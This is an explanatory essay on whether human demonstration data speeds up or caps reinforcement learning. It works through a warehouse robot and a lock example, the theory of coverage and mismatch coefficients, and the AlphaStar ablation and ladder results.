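# Whether human demonstration data helps or caps reinforcement learning that builds on it

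## How reinforcement learning uses human demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts toward actions that scored well. The developers of many well-known systems first trained them to copy recorded human behavior, then switched to trial and error. Whether the copying helps or limits the final result is unsettled, and the two best-known cases point in opposite directions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, became far weaker when they removed the human data from its training. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games and beat predecessors that had started from them (Google DeepMind, 2017).

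### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a shelf to a packing desk. It passes ten junctions on the way, each with four exits, and a wrong exit ends the attempt. It can take the main aisle, which takes 60 seconds, or a route through the loading dock, which splits off at the third junction and takes 40 seconds. A delivery earns 100 points minus the number of seconds it takes, so the aisle earns 40 points and the dock earns 60. A failed attempt earns nothing. These points are the reward. The policy is the rule that gives each exit a probability at each junction. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights.

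Suppose a robot that learns from scratch starts with random weights that give every exit a probability of one quarter. Its chance of delivering a parcel by either route is then about one in 524,000. Until the first delivery, every attempt scores zero, so the scores carry no information about which exits to prefer. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it arrives only after a long run of correct actions. The robot has to find that first reward through exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown.

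If a person steers the robot a hundred times, always by the aisle, a log of every junction and the exit chosen there is a set of demonstrations. Imitation learning trains the policy to predict the person's exit at each junction, without using the points. This is a form of supervised learning, which Li (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes from reinforcement learning by the kind of feedback: supervised learning has labeled answers, while reinforcement learning has only evaluations of what the learner did.

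If the copy picks the person's exit 95% of the time, it delivers about 60% of its parcels, so reinforcement learning that starts from it collects reward from the first few attempts. But the person never drove past the turn to the dock, so on that stretch the copied policy is presumably no better than chance. Its odds of delivering through the dock are roughly one in 1.1 million, almost the same as the random robot's. A robot learning from scratch is as likely to make its first delivery through the dock as through the aisle, but when learning starts from the copy, aisle deliveries outnumber dock deliveries by about 650,000 to one, and each of them makes the aisle more probable. The probability that the starting policy gives to the behavior a good solution needs is usually called coverage. The demonstrations gave the robot excellent coverage of a decent route but did not improve its coverage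 of the best one.

### Four places where human data can enter

The simplest way to use human demonstrations is to train a policy to imitate them, then use the resulting weights as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations are not used again. Only the behavior learned from imitation keeps the policy close to human behavior, and later training can overwrite it.

Developers can also add a standing penalty. Training then maximizes

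expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ imitation policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and equals zero when they match. The number β sets the price of departing. AlphaStar's agents paid a penalty of this type throughout reinforcement learning, whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the policy trained on human games.

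A different approach keeps the demonstrations themselves in the training data. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) did this for Atari video games. The network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and it trains on samples from a store of past experience. New experience ordinarily overwrites old, but here the program could overwrite only its own games, never the human ones. The researchers also added a training term that pushes the estimated value of the human's action above the values of the alternatives by a set margin. This term applies only to situations in the human recordings, so it has no direct effect on the estimates for other situations.

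Human data can also supply goals or strategies. In some of AlphaStar's training games, the developers sampled a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and rewarded the agent for following it. In the warehouse, the agent would get a bonus for passing the same checkpoints as the person. It could still choose its exact steering, but the human data would determine which broad plans it practiced, because a plan that no human had used would earn no bonus.

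A system can combine these uses freely. AlphaStar used the starting weights, the penalty and the human strategies together, so "without human data" can mean removing any of several quite different things.

### Faster, reachable, or lower

People who say that human data helps may mean that it speeds up learning or that learning would have failed without it, while those who say it hurts usually mean that it lowers the best result. These claims concern different parts of a learning curve, the plot of score against training time, though people conflate them. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys methods that carry skill from one task to another, and its measures apply equally well to human data. It distinguishes the jumpstart (the score before any learning on the new task), the time to threshold (the training needed to reach a chosen score) and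 the asymptotic performance (the score that learning eventually reaches).

The claim that demonstrations speed up learning is the easiest to establish. Hester and colleagues found that the comparison program, which had no demonstrations, needed an average of 83 million steps to catch up with their program, which did.

Reachability is harder to define because it always depends on the training budget. At one simulated attempt per second, the robot that starts from scratch can expect its first delivery after about six days in a warehouse with ten junctions, but after seventeen years in one with fifteen. The learning method is the same, but the larger warehouse changes the question from how fast the robot learns to whether, for practical purposes, it learns at all.

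In recent work on language models, imitation takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce example answers. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which trains models to choose software tools without taking more access than the job needs, reports that reinforcement learning failed on the raw pretrained model because the model struggled to write valid tool calls and worthless attempts dominated the training. After supervised fine-tuning, the rewards rose steadily. *ACLArena* (2026) reports something similar for search tasks, where skipping the fine-tuning led to fewer outputs in a valid format and more that broke off early. It credits the examples with teaching the interface and the basic actions, and reinforcement learning with most of the gain in skill. Examples can therefore be necessary for reinforcement learning to work even if they contribute little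 of the finished system's ability.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the supervised stage is essential when the model does not know the task or cannot produce enough successes of its own. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly says that reinforcement learning often stalls in harder domains unless it starts from strong demonstrations. Neither claim rules out that better exploration could also have found the solution. Hester and colleagues describe demonstrations in the hardest Atari games as usable "in place of smarter exploration", which suggests that smarter exploration might work too.

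Human data could raise a learner's starting performance and speed up its learning, yet still lower the best result it reaches. Taylor and Stone describe the general pattern, in which a learner that does well early collects less total reward, given enough training, than a slower one that levels off slightly higher. Short experiments will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of human data.

What counts as the "best result" also depends on the test. *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares a robot's starting policy with two versions trained further, one by reinforcement learning alone and one by reinforcement learning with demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. On ordinary test objects, both versions gained about 20 percentage points, and the demonstrations made no clear difference. On a set of hard cases that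 had no demonstrations, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone did about 10 points worse than the starting policy, while the version with demonstrations stayed level with it. The demonstrations seem to have preserved a skill that reinforcement learning alone weakened, which an average over ordinary objects would not have shown.

### Three ways a cap could arise

Below, a "cap" means a limit that the human data places on final performance. A slow start or an awkward early phase doesn't count.

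The most familiar cap applies to policies trained only by imitation. A policy that only predicts what the demonstrator would do cannot tell a good action from a common one. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes the demonstrations as an upper bound on such a policy's performance and says that exceeding it requires a performance criterion, such as a reward. Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation did worse than the human player in all 42 of their games. More data does not always remove the cap. *FetchMan* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to walk to an object and pick it up, increased the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 150,000, but success levelled off below the demonstrator (a scripted controller, not a person). Its developers then turned to reinforcement learning to get past that level.

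Imitation can sometimes outperform the person it copies, so "cannot exceed" is a little too strong. If the person in the warehouse takes a random wrong exit one time in ten, only 35% of their runs succeed, but a policy that always picks their most frequent exit succeeds every time. Imitation can average out scattered mistakes, but it cannot discover the dock, because the demonstrations don't include it.

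Training a system only to imitate human demonstrations does cap its performance, but this is very weak evidence of a cap on systems that go on to use reinforcement learning, because the reward is there to lift it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) is often cited for its remark that expert data "may impose a ceiling". That remark is about systems trained to replicate expert decisions, and it leaves open whether a ceiling remains once such a system starts to practice.

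The cap could remain if the warm start narrows what the system later tries. If the imitation stage continues until the robot's copy matches the person's exit 99% of the time, the robot delivers 90% of its parcels, up from 60%, but the chance of a dock delivery drops from one in 1.1 million to one in 5 million. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that learn to navigate the screens of a computer program. Versions of a model made between one and five passes through the supervised examples, and each then went through reinforcement learning. The one-pass version began with a lower reward, but it learned faster and settled at the highest level. The paper suggests that this version explored more widely because its biases were less entrenched. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training on varied examples gave scores 5% lower than training on repeated ones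 before reinforcement learning, but 5.94% higher after it. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also includes work in which early checkpoints from the supervised stage were better starting points than late ones.

These studies compare more imitation with less, or one set of examples with another. They show that too much warm-starting can hurt, but leave open whether skipping it would have been better. The examples also often come from other models, so the effect, if it is general, would be a result of imitation itself, not of human data in particular.

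A standing penalty creates a cap that no amount of training removes. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective above gives each route a probability proportional to its probability under the imitation policy, multiplied by e^(reward/β). The 95% copy favored the aisle by 650,000 to one. With β at 2, the finished robot uses the dock for about 3% of its deliveries, though the dock's reward is 50% higher. With β at 1, it uses the dock for more than 99%. The penalty can therefore have almost no effect or almost entirely prevent the better behavior, depending on β and on how improbable that behavior was in the copy. A warm start without a penalty has no such fixed limit, because enough exploration can in principle undo its effect, although the exploration needed may exceed any budget.

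### What a fair test needs

To test whether human data caps a system, an experimenter would train it once with the data and once without, keeping the architecture, learning algorithm and amount of computation the same, and continue both runs until progress stops. Most published comparisons do not meet all of these conditions.

Some comparisons change more than the data. Hester and colleagues gave both of their programs the same network architecture and strengthened the baseline with one of their own improvements. But the baseline still lacked the demonstrations, the imitation stage, the margin term and a form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. The imitation stage and the margin term require demonstrations, but the baseline could have used the regularization without them.

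Deciding when to stop training is the harder requirement. Taylor and Stone point out that it can be difficult to tell whether a learner has converged, and that convergence may take prohibitively long. The grasping comparison uses scores from training iteration 150, so it doesn't show how the methods compare later. Researchers can also either count the time spent on earlier learning or leave it out. For human data, that time includes the hours people spent playing or steering. This choice can change which method appears to learn faster, but not which reaches the higher final level, provided that both runs have levelled off.

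Neither the AlphaStar comparison nor the AlphaGo comparison settles whether human demonstrations help or cap reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues ran the AlphaStar comparison in a simplified setup and stopped it at 10 billion steps. AlphaGo Zero differed from the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in its network, inputs and search as well as in its use of human games, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

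## Theory: when a human starting point makes a solution findable and when it hides a better one

A mathematical example can vary the human data and hold everything else fixed, unlike the comparisons between real systems. Suppose a lock requires 20 choices in a row, each from 10 options. The learner can see its earlier choices but gets no reward until the end. The sequence that people know earns 1 point. A better sequence, which no demonstrator has used, earns 2 points. It matches the human sequence for the first 15 choices and differs at each of the last five. All other sequences earn nothing.

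### One lock, two sequences

A policy that chooses evenly among the options has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of producing the human sequence. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take about three billion years to get its first reward. An imitator that chooses the demonstrated option 90% of the time at each step succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts.

Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1% to each of the five unfamiliar options in the better sequence, which is roughly an even share of what the person's choice leaves over. The imitator's chance of producing the whole sequence is then 0.9¹⁵ × 0.01⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A policy that imitates the person for 15 steps and then chooses each option with equal probability has a chance of 0.9¹⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

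| Starting policy | Human sequence (1 point) | Better sequence (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Even choice at every step | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Imitates all 20 steps | 12% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Imitates 15 steps, undecided over the last five | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the same thousand attempts per second, the undecided policy would find the better sequence after about eight minutes on average, and the full imitator after about a year and a half. The full imitator is still two billion times more likely to find it than random play is. The same demonstrations help over the first 15 steps and make the better option harder to find over the last five, so whether human data appears to help or hurt depends on whether the imitator is compared with random play or with the undecided policy.

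Reinforcement learning can make these odds worse. The imitator earns a point on about one in eight attempts, and each point makes the human choices more probable. Once each human choice has a 99% probability, with the remaining 1% spread evenly among the alternatives, the chance of the better sequence is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 14,000 times lower than before training.

The difficulty comes largely from the five changes paying off only together. If each change earned part of the extra point by itself, reinforcement learning could learn them one at a time, because the imitator would make exactly one of them, with everything else right, about once in 150 attempts. A human habit is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the better alternative requires several changes made together.

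### Learning only where the policy goes

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, use a policy's own attempts to estimate which changes to its weights will raise the reward. They get no information about situations the policy never reaches. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows how much this can hinder learning.

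One of their examples is a chain of states, which are situations where the learner has to choose an action. Two of the three actions lead away from the goal and one leads toward it. With 50 states, a policy that chooses each action with equal probability needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then every sensible estimate of the direction of improvement is zero.

Their other example is closer to the problem of a human starting point, though it contains no human data. It has two states, and the initial policy spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Learning to stay in the first state brings some reward, but it also reduces visits to the second, where the policy would have to improve to do better. The share of time in the second state falls as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. Kakade and Langford computed this for idealized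 training with infinitesimally small updates, so noisy estimates did not cause the plateau. They accept that the method might eventually find a good policy, but object that it could take unreasonably long. On a learning curve, a plateau like this would be hard to tell from a cap.

To measure the problem in general, they compare where the best policy goes with where training goes. In simplified notation, their bound is

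shortfall from the best policy ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × the largest value, over all states, of (visits by the best policy ÷ visits during training)

where ε is an upper limit on the improvement still available, averaged over the states that training visits, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The ratio of visits is the mismatch coefficient. If the best policy often passes through a state that training almost never visits, a large mistake there barely affects ε but may cost a lot of reward.

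The result assumes that the designer can restart the learner in states drawn from a chosen distribution, and that a subroutine can find nearly the best available improvement, averaged over the states visited. Under these assumptions, Kakade and Langford prove that their algorithm improves with every update, with high probability, and stops after a limited number of updates. The choice of restart distribution affects the quality of the final policy but not this limit.

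In the lock, the state that matters most is the one before the last choice. For the human sequence, the best policy always reaches that state, random play reaches it once in 10¹⁹ attempts, and the imitator reaches it 13.5% of the time. Ignoring discounting, demonstrations therefore cut the mismatch from 10¹⁹ to about 7. For the better sequence, the imitator's mismatch is about 5 × 10⁸. Because the result is an upper bound on the shortfall, a large mismatch means that success is no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that training will fail.

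*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) later called this ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient and used it to express how hard exploration is. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) added that the coefficient is finite only if the starting distribution includes every state in the distribution it has to cover, and that with evenly spread starts it cannot exceed the number of states. Spreading the starts evenly is hard in practice, because someone has to know 19 of the lock's 20 choices to start a learner one choice away from opening it.

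### Demonstrations as starting positions

Kakade and Langford suggested choosing the restart states from prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go, and demonstrations are an obvious source of that knowledge. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses them in roughly this way. A fixed guide policy, which can come from imitation, controls the first part of each attempt, and then an exploration policy takes over and learns by reinforcement. At first the guide policy controls almost the whole attempt. As the exploration policy improves, it takes over earlier, until the guide policy is no longer used.

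In the lock, the 90% imitator is the guide, and the exploration policy starts by choosing evenly among the options. In the first stage, the guide makes the first 19 choices and the exploration policy makes only the last. The guide gets all 19 right 13.5% of the time and the exploration policy picks the right option one time in ten, so the first reward takes about 74 attempts. In the next stage, the exploration policy makes the last two choices, but it has already learned the final one. If a single success is enough to learn each choice, all 20 stages together take about 650 attempts on average, compared with 10²⁰ for random play.

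Uchendu and colleagues prove both sides of this contrast for a general class of problems. They adapt a 1993 result about a lock with two options per step to show how slow learning can be without a guide. Their learner mostly takes the action it rates best, and chooses evenly while all its ratings are zero. In a lock with H steps, it needs at least 2^H attempts on average to see the first reward. If a guide visits every state the best policy visits, with a mismatch of at most C, the number of attempts needed grows as a power of H instead of exponentially.

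The assumption covers only the states the guide visits. The guide's actions in those states can be arbitrarily bad, because the exploration policy learns its own. If the exploration policy takes over after 15 choices and still chooses evenly, its chance of finding the better sequence is 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the undecided policy's and far above the full imitator's. A neural network might carry human habits over into the unfamiliar states, which would lower that chance. Demonstrations that only bring the learner to a promising position seem less likely to hide a better ending than demonstrations that also set its preferences from there on.

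The negative half applies only to learners that explore by chance. Uchendu and colleagues point out that methods which deliberately seek out uncertain actions can learn efficiently from scratch. In their lock, the learner can tell the state on the correct path from the state off it, so a learner that tracked and sought out untried actions would need at most 390 attempts to exhaust a version with 20 steps and 10 options, with no human help. They don't rely on such methods because a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate well. If the lock gave no sign of progress before the end, even these methods would not help, and a learner would need some outside hint about the sequence.

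A guide can also do harm. Uchendu and colleagues describe a guide trained to stand still in a maze. Learning with this guide could be slower than with random exploration until the learning policy has full control.

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a learner that keeps the recorded data alongside its own experience, as Hester and colleagues' Atari program did. It adapts Q-learning, the basic method that program used, and proves that the adapted version needs only manageable amounts of data and computation under two conditions. The recordings must support a high-quality policy, and the environment must have bounded bilinear rank, a technical limit on its structural complexity. Unlike the guarantees for policy-gradient methods, this one needs no assumption about how well the initial distribution covers the relevant states. But recordings of the human sequence support only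 a policy worth 1 point, so the first condition fails for the 2-point policy.

Showing that an algorithm learns efficiently with the recordings also doesn't establish that it learns faster because of them. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) examines whether the recordings speed up learning in problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. It notes that theory had lagged behind experiments in which combining recordings with new experience worked better than using either alone.

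### Samples and rewards in language models

For a language model, an attempt is a whole response, and each step adds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how the starting model limits the result of reinforcement learning. They count separately how many responses the algorithm draws and how many of those it has to score.

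Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the probability under the best policy to the probability under the starting model. Informally, it is the number of responses one would have to draw from the starting model to get a good one. For the imitator in the lock, it is about 8 for the human sequence and 5 × 10¹⁰ for the better one.

Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage raises the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case. An algorithm that learns about responses only by sampling must draw a number of them that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by the standing penalty, unless it scores a substantial fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a case in which a single good response is hidden among the others. The algorithm can either search blindly through the possible policy settings, which takes exponentially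 long when there are many of them, or keep sampling from the starting model until the good response appears.

The number of scored responses, by contrast, need not depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that draws many responses from the starting model but asks for a reward only when a response differs enough from those it has already scored. The number of responses it must draw still rises with the coverage coefficient. They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that changing the training objective to encourage exploration cannot achieve the same efficiency if the algorithm explores only with policies of the usual form.

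These theorems assume a simple kind of policy, roughly a network in which training changes only the last layer, and assume that such a policy can represent the best solution. Foster and colleagues call extending the theorems to more general networks perhaps the most important question they leave open. They also cite work that found good coverage in existing models on tasks of interest, which is separate from the evidence from training experiments.

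A further result covers algorithms that can return to a half-finished response and explore from there. If the best policy has the assumed simple form at every step, the work such an algorithm needs depends on the largest ratio at a single step. This can be far smaller than the ratio over the whole sequence, since a ratio of 2 at each step can mean a ratio of 2^H over H steps. In the lock example, the imitator's worst single-step ratio for the better sequence is 100, because it gives the needed option a probability of 1%, while a policy that chooses evenly among the options has a ratio of 10. The imitator is the worse starting point by this measure, although it is far better when measured over whole sequences. Whether human data appears to help or hinder can therefore depend on whether the learner can go back to a partial solution and try a different next step.

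### What a standing penalty does to rare actions

The obstacles so far all concern search. A standing penalty of weight β also changes which policy is optimal. As in the warehouse, the best policy under the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to its prior (its probability under the imitation policy) times e^(reward/β). This follows from setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1.

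Suppose an action has a prior probability of 10⁻⁶ and earns 1 point more than every alternative. With β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the probability rises to 99.8%. The probability changes this sharply because the reward is divided by β in the exponent.

In the lock, the better sequence has twice the reward of the human one. With β = 0.1, a penalty tied to the full imitator still leaves the better sequence with a probability of about four in a million. If the same penalty is tied to the policy that favors no action over the last five steps, that probability ends at 99.9%. The two policies agree on the first 15 steps, so the results differ because the full imitator is confident in the last five, where the human data is misleading.

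The penalty also explains the limit in Foster and colleagues' theorem. If rewards differ by at most 1 point, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was at the start. A heavy penalty makes the search easier, but only because it brings the target closer to the starting model. An algorithm can satisfy such an efficiency guarantee and still never use the better sequence.

### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

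In the warehouse, a copy could beat an error-prone demonstrator by always picking the exit the demonstrator chose most often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when a copy can beat its demonstrators. They first prove that it cannot when several experts each label every kind of input equally often and the model, with unlimited data, copies their mixture exactly. The model then behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each input, so its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. The proof does not apply if different experts handle different inputs, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case open.

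A model trained on experts' demonstrations can outperform the best expert by sampling at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most probable option; near zero, the model almost always picks it. When experts make different mistakes but tend to agree on good actions, low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always picking the most probable option does. They give two cases where this happens: a single expert who is right except for random errors, and a group of experts who are each perfect on a different part of the task and random elsewhere.

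A chess experiment tested the idea using about a billion games from the website Lichess. Separate models were trained on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 on Glicko-2, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The models saw only the moves and the result as text, with no board, rules or player ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

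Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders that other weak players would not have made. Each model's rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and not from matches against people, so the claim that the models outplayed their sources is an inference.

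Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. The moves in their data did vary less as the rating limit rose, although they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mostly openings and endgames. The models were also small and played without being shown the board, so 1500 may have been near the limit for such a model. Either way, the result is good evidence that imitation can beat its demonstrators by removing their errors, and very weak evidence that it can go beyond what they know. Zhang and colleagues also say that the effect offers no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise.

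*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, widens the claim by distinguishing three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. It studies them with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts. Like the earlier work, it finds that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

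The lock shows that an imitator can surpass its demonstrators and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. An imitator that always takes its most probable option opens the lock every time, but its chance of producing the better sequence drops from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to zero. Suppose that one demonstrator in a hundred knew the better ending and played it as reliably as the others played theirs. An exact imitator of the whole group would produce the better sequence about once in 800 attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to find it quickly. Sampling at a temperature near zero would remove the better sequence again, because the imitator would choose the option that most demonstrators chose.

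## Removing human data from AlphaStar

StarCraft II poses the same problem as the lock, but the game is too complex for anyone to calculate the odds. Two players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases, in real time and with much of the opponent's activity hidden. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, because every action specifies what to do, which units do it, where, and when to act next. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. The game itself rewards AlphaStar only at the end, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

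The figure of 10²⁶ overstates the difficulty, since many of these actions have similar or even identical effects. Vinyals and colleagues give an example that better explains why exploration is hard. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often if it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them. As with the better ending of the lock, the changes help only when the agent makes them together, here through a precise sequence of actions, over thousands of steps, that both builds the aircraft and uses them well.

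*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

### How AlphaStar used human games

AlphaStar's developers started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the official ranking. For each of the game's three races, which are sides with different units and buildings, they trained a policy by imitation, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. The further training raised the policy's win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% when both players were Protoss, one of the races. The Elite bot is the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, but DeepMind (2019), announcing the first version of AlphaStar, placed it at around gold level, the third-lowest of seven leagues for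 human players.

AlphaStar then trained with reinforcement learning, using the warm start, the standing penalty and the rewards for following human strategies. To set these rewards, the developers recorded the first 20 buildings and units a player made, along with everything else that appeared in the game, and rewarded AlphaStar's main agents for matching that record. Each type of reward was active 25% of the time, and in some games the agent had no assigned strategy and could choose its own.

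The full AlphaStar system also used human data in its training league, a growing collection of agents that played one another. Some of these agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The developers periodically reset exploiters to the weights of the imitation policy, so new opponents that started from human play kept entering the league.

### What each use of the data added

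Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of human data with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how its performance changes. They used 11,000 games to rate each version in Elo points, which work like the Glicko-2 ratings in the chess experiment.

| Player | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Program that never acts | 0 |
| **Reinforcement learning, no human data** | **149** |
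| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| **Imitation only** | **936** |
| **Warm start, then reinforcement learning** | **1,020** |
| **The same, plus the standing penalty** | **1,400** |
| **The same, plus human strategy statistics** | **1,540** |

Without human data, the agent's final rating was closer to that of a program that does nothing than to that of the Very Easy bot. An agent trained only to imitate human play rated 787 points higher.

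Adding reinforcement learning after the warm start raised the rating by only 84 points over imitation. Vinyals and colleagues give a formula for converting rating gaps into win rates, and an approximation that gives somewhat higher figures. By these two methods, an 84-point lead means winning 55% to 58% of games. The standing penalty added 380 points, enough to win 72% to 83% of games against the version without it, and the strategy statistics added another 140. Continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning therefore accounted for 520 of the 604 points between pure imitation and the best version. The win rates are only rough. The imitation policy's rating lead over the Elite bot implies a win rate of 70% to 80%, but it actually won 87% of their games before the extra training on strong players' games and 96% after it.

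The warm start still put the agent 871 points above the one with no human data, although imitation accounts for nearly all of that lead. The developers added the components in a fixed order, so the ablation didn't test the penalty without the warm start, or the strategy statistics without the penalty.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the published results, suggests why a warm start might not be enough. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on them. The neglected strategies then look even worse, and the agent eventually abandons them. A penalty for departing from the imitation policy discourages this. In the lock, a permanent penalty could keep a better sequence rare however long training lasted, whereas in AlphaStar it seems to have kept useful strategies available. It could have had both effects in AlphaStar. The ablation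 can't rule this out, because it compares a permanent penalty only with no penalty, not with one that fades as the agent improves.

The choice of test opponents may also have favored human-like play. The opponents included agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies and 40 early agents from the full league, whose training had started from human games. A version that kept a broad range of human strategies was well prepared for them. This might explain part of the gain from the penalty and the strategy statistics, but it seems very unlikely to explain why the agent without human data rated below the Very Easy bot.

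### What 10 billion steps can show

The ablation used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and 10¹⁰ training steps. AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps per second, so the ablation's training would have taken roughly 2.3 days. The full agents trained for 44 days, about 19 times as long. The ablation shows that AlphaStar's method needed human data to make much progress in two days, but it doesn't show what the method could have learned without it in 44 days or a year.

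Another experiment in the same setup shows that an agent's rating can fall short of what it could eventually reach. AlphaStar had a limit on how many actions it could take per minute. When the developers doubled the limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and when they removed the limit, it fell to 1,392. An agent allowed to act faster can still play exactly as before, so its best possible play can't be worse. The drop must come from how the agent learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent more effort on refining small-scale fighting than on learning diverse strategies. Likewise, the low rating of the agent without human data doesn't prove that its ability was permanently limited.

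Adding exploiters to the league raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824 points in the same number of steps and with no additional human games, so the human data had not capped them at 1,540.

The network's design may also have put the agent without human data at a disadvantage, separate from any problem with exploration. The developers chose the components of AlphaStar's network by how well they performed in imitation learning. A network chosen for learning from scratch might have done better, although it would have had to close a large performance gap.

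DeepMind's post claims more than the ablation supports when it says there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. This is plausible, but prior knowledge doesn't have to come from recordings of human play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI Five reached superhuman performance in Dota 2, another complex video game, without human demonstrations but with frequent hand-designed rewards. In StarCraft II itself, *TStarBots* (2018) describes agents that beat the game's cheating built-in opponents. One agent chose among predefined "macro actions" that each bundle many small steps, and another relied on hand-written rules. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the human games, they didn't replace them with any help of this kind.

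### Why the ladder results cannot reveal a cap

AlphaStar also played people anonymously on the game's official ladder. The imitation policy reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The recorded games it had learned from came from players rated above 3,500, and the final 16,000 from players above 6,200, so its rating was near the bottom of that range. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league.

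The gain of more than 2,300 points shows that reinforcement learning took AlphaStar far beyond what imitation had achieved. It doesn't show whether human data limited the result. That would require a comparison with an equally well-trained agent that hadn't used the data, and all three versions that played on the ladder (the imitation policy, a version from day 27 and the final one) had learned from human games.

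The final ratings are close to those of the strongest players in the training data, roughly as expected if the human data had held AlphaStar back, but there are other explanations. The main agents improved steadily throughout training, so they might have improved further after day 44. The developers also restricted AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map to make the matches fair. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who helped design the restrictions, had a rating of about 6,335, so AlphaStar was playing at around a professional's level under similar conditions.

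Human data may have kept AlphaStar from using a helpful ability, though the evidence is slight. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it didn't seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to "the human prior", meaning the habits it had learned from people. They cite a professional player's assessment and didn't measure how much the unused ability would have helped. Still, AlphaStar clearly didn't just repeat human strategies. Diego Schwimer, another professional, described its style as entirely its own and said it made him question how much of the game professionals had explored.

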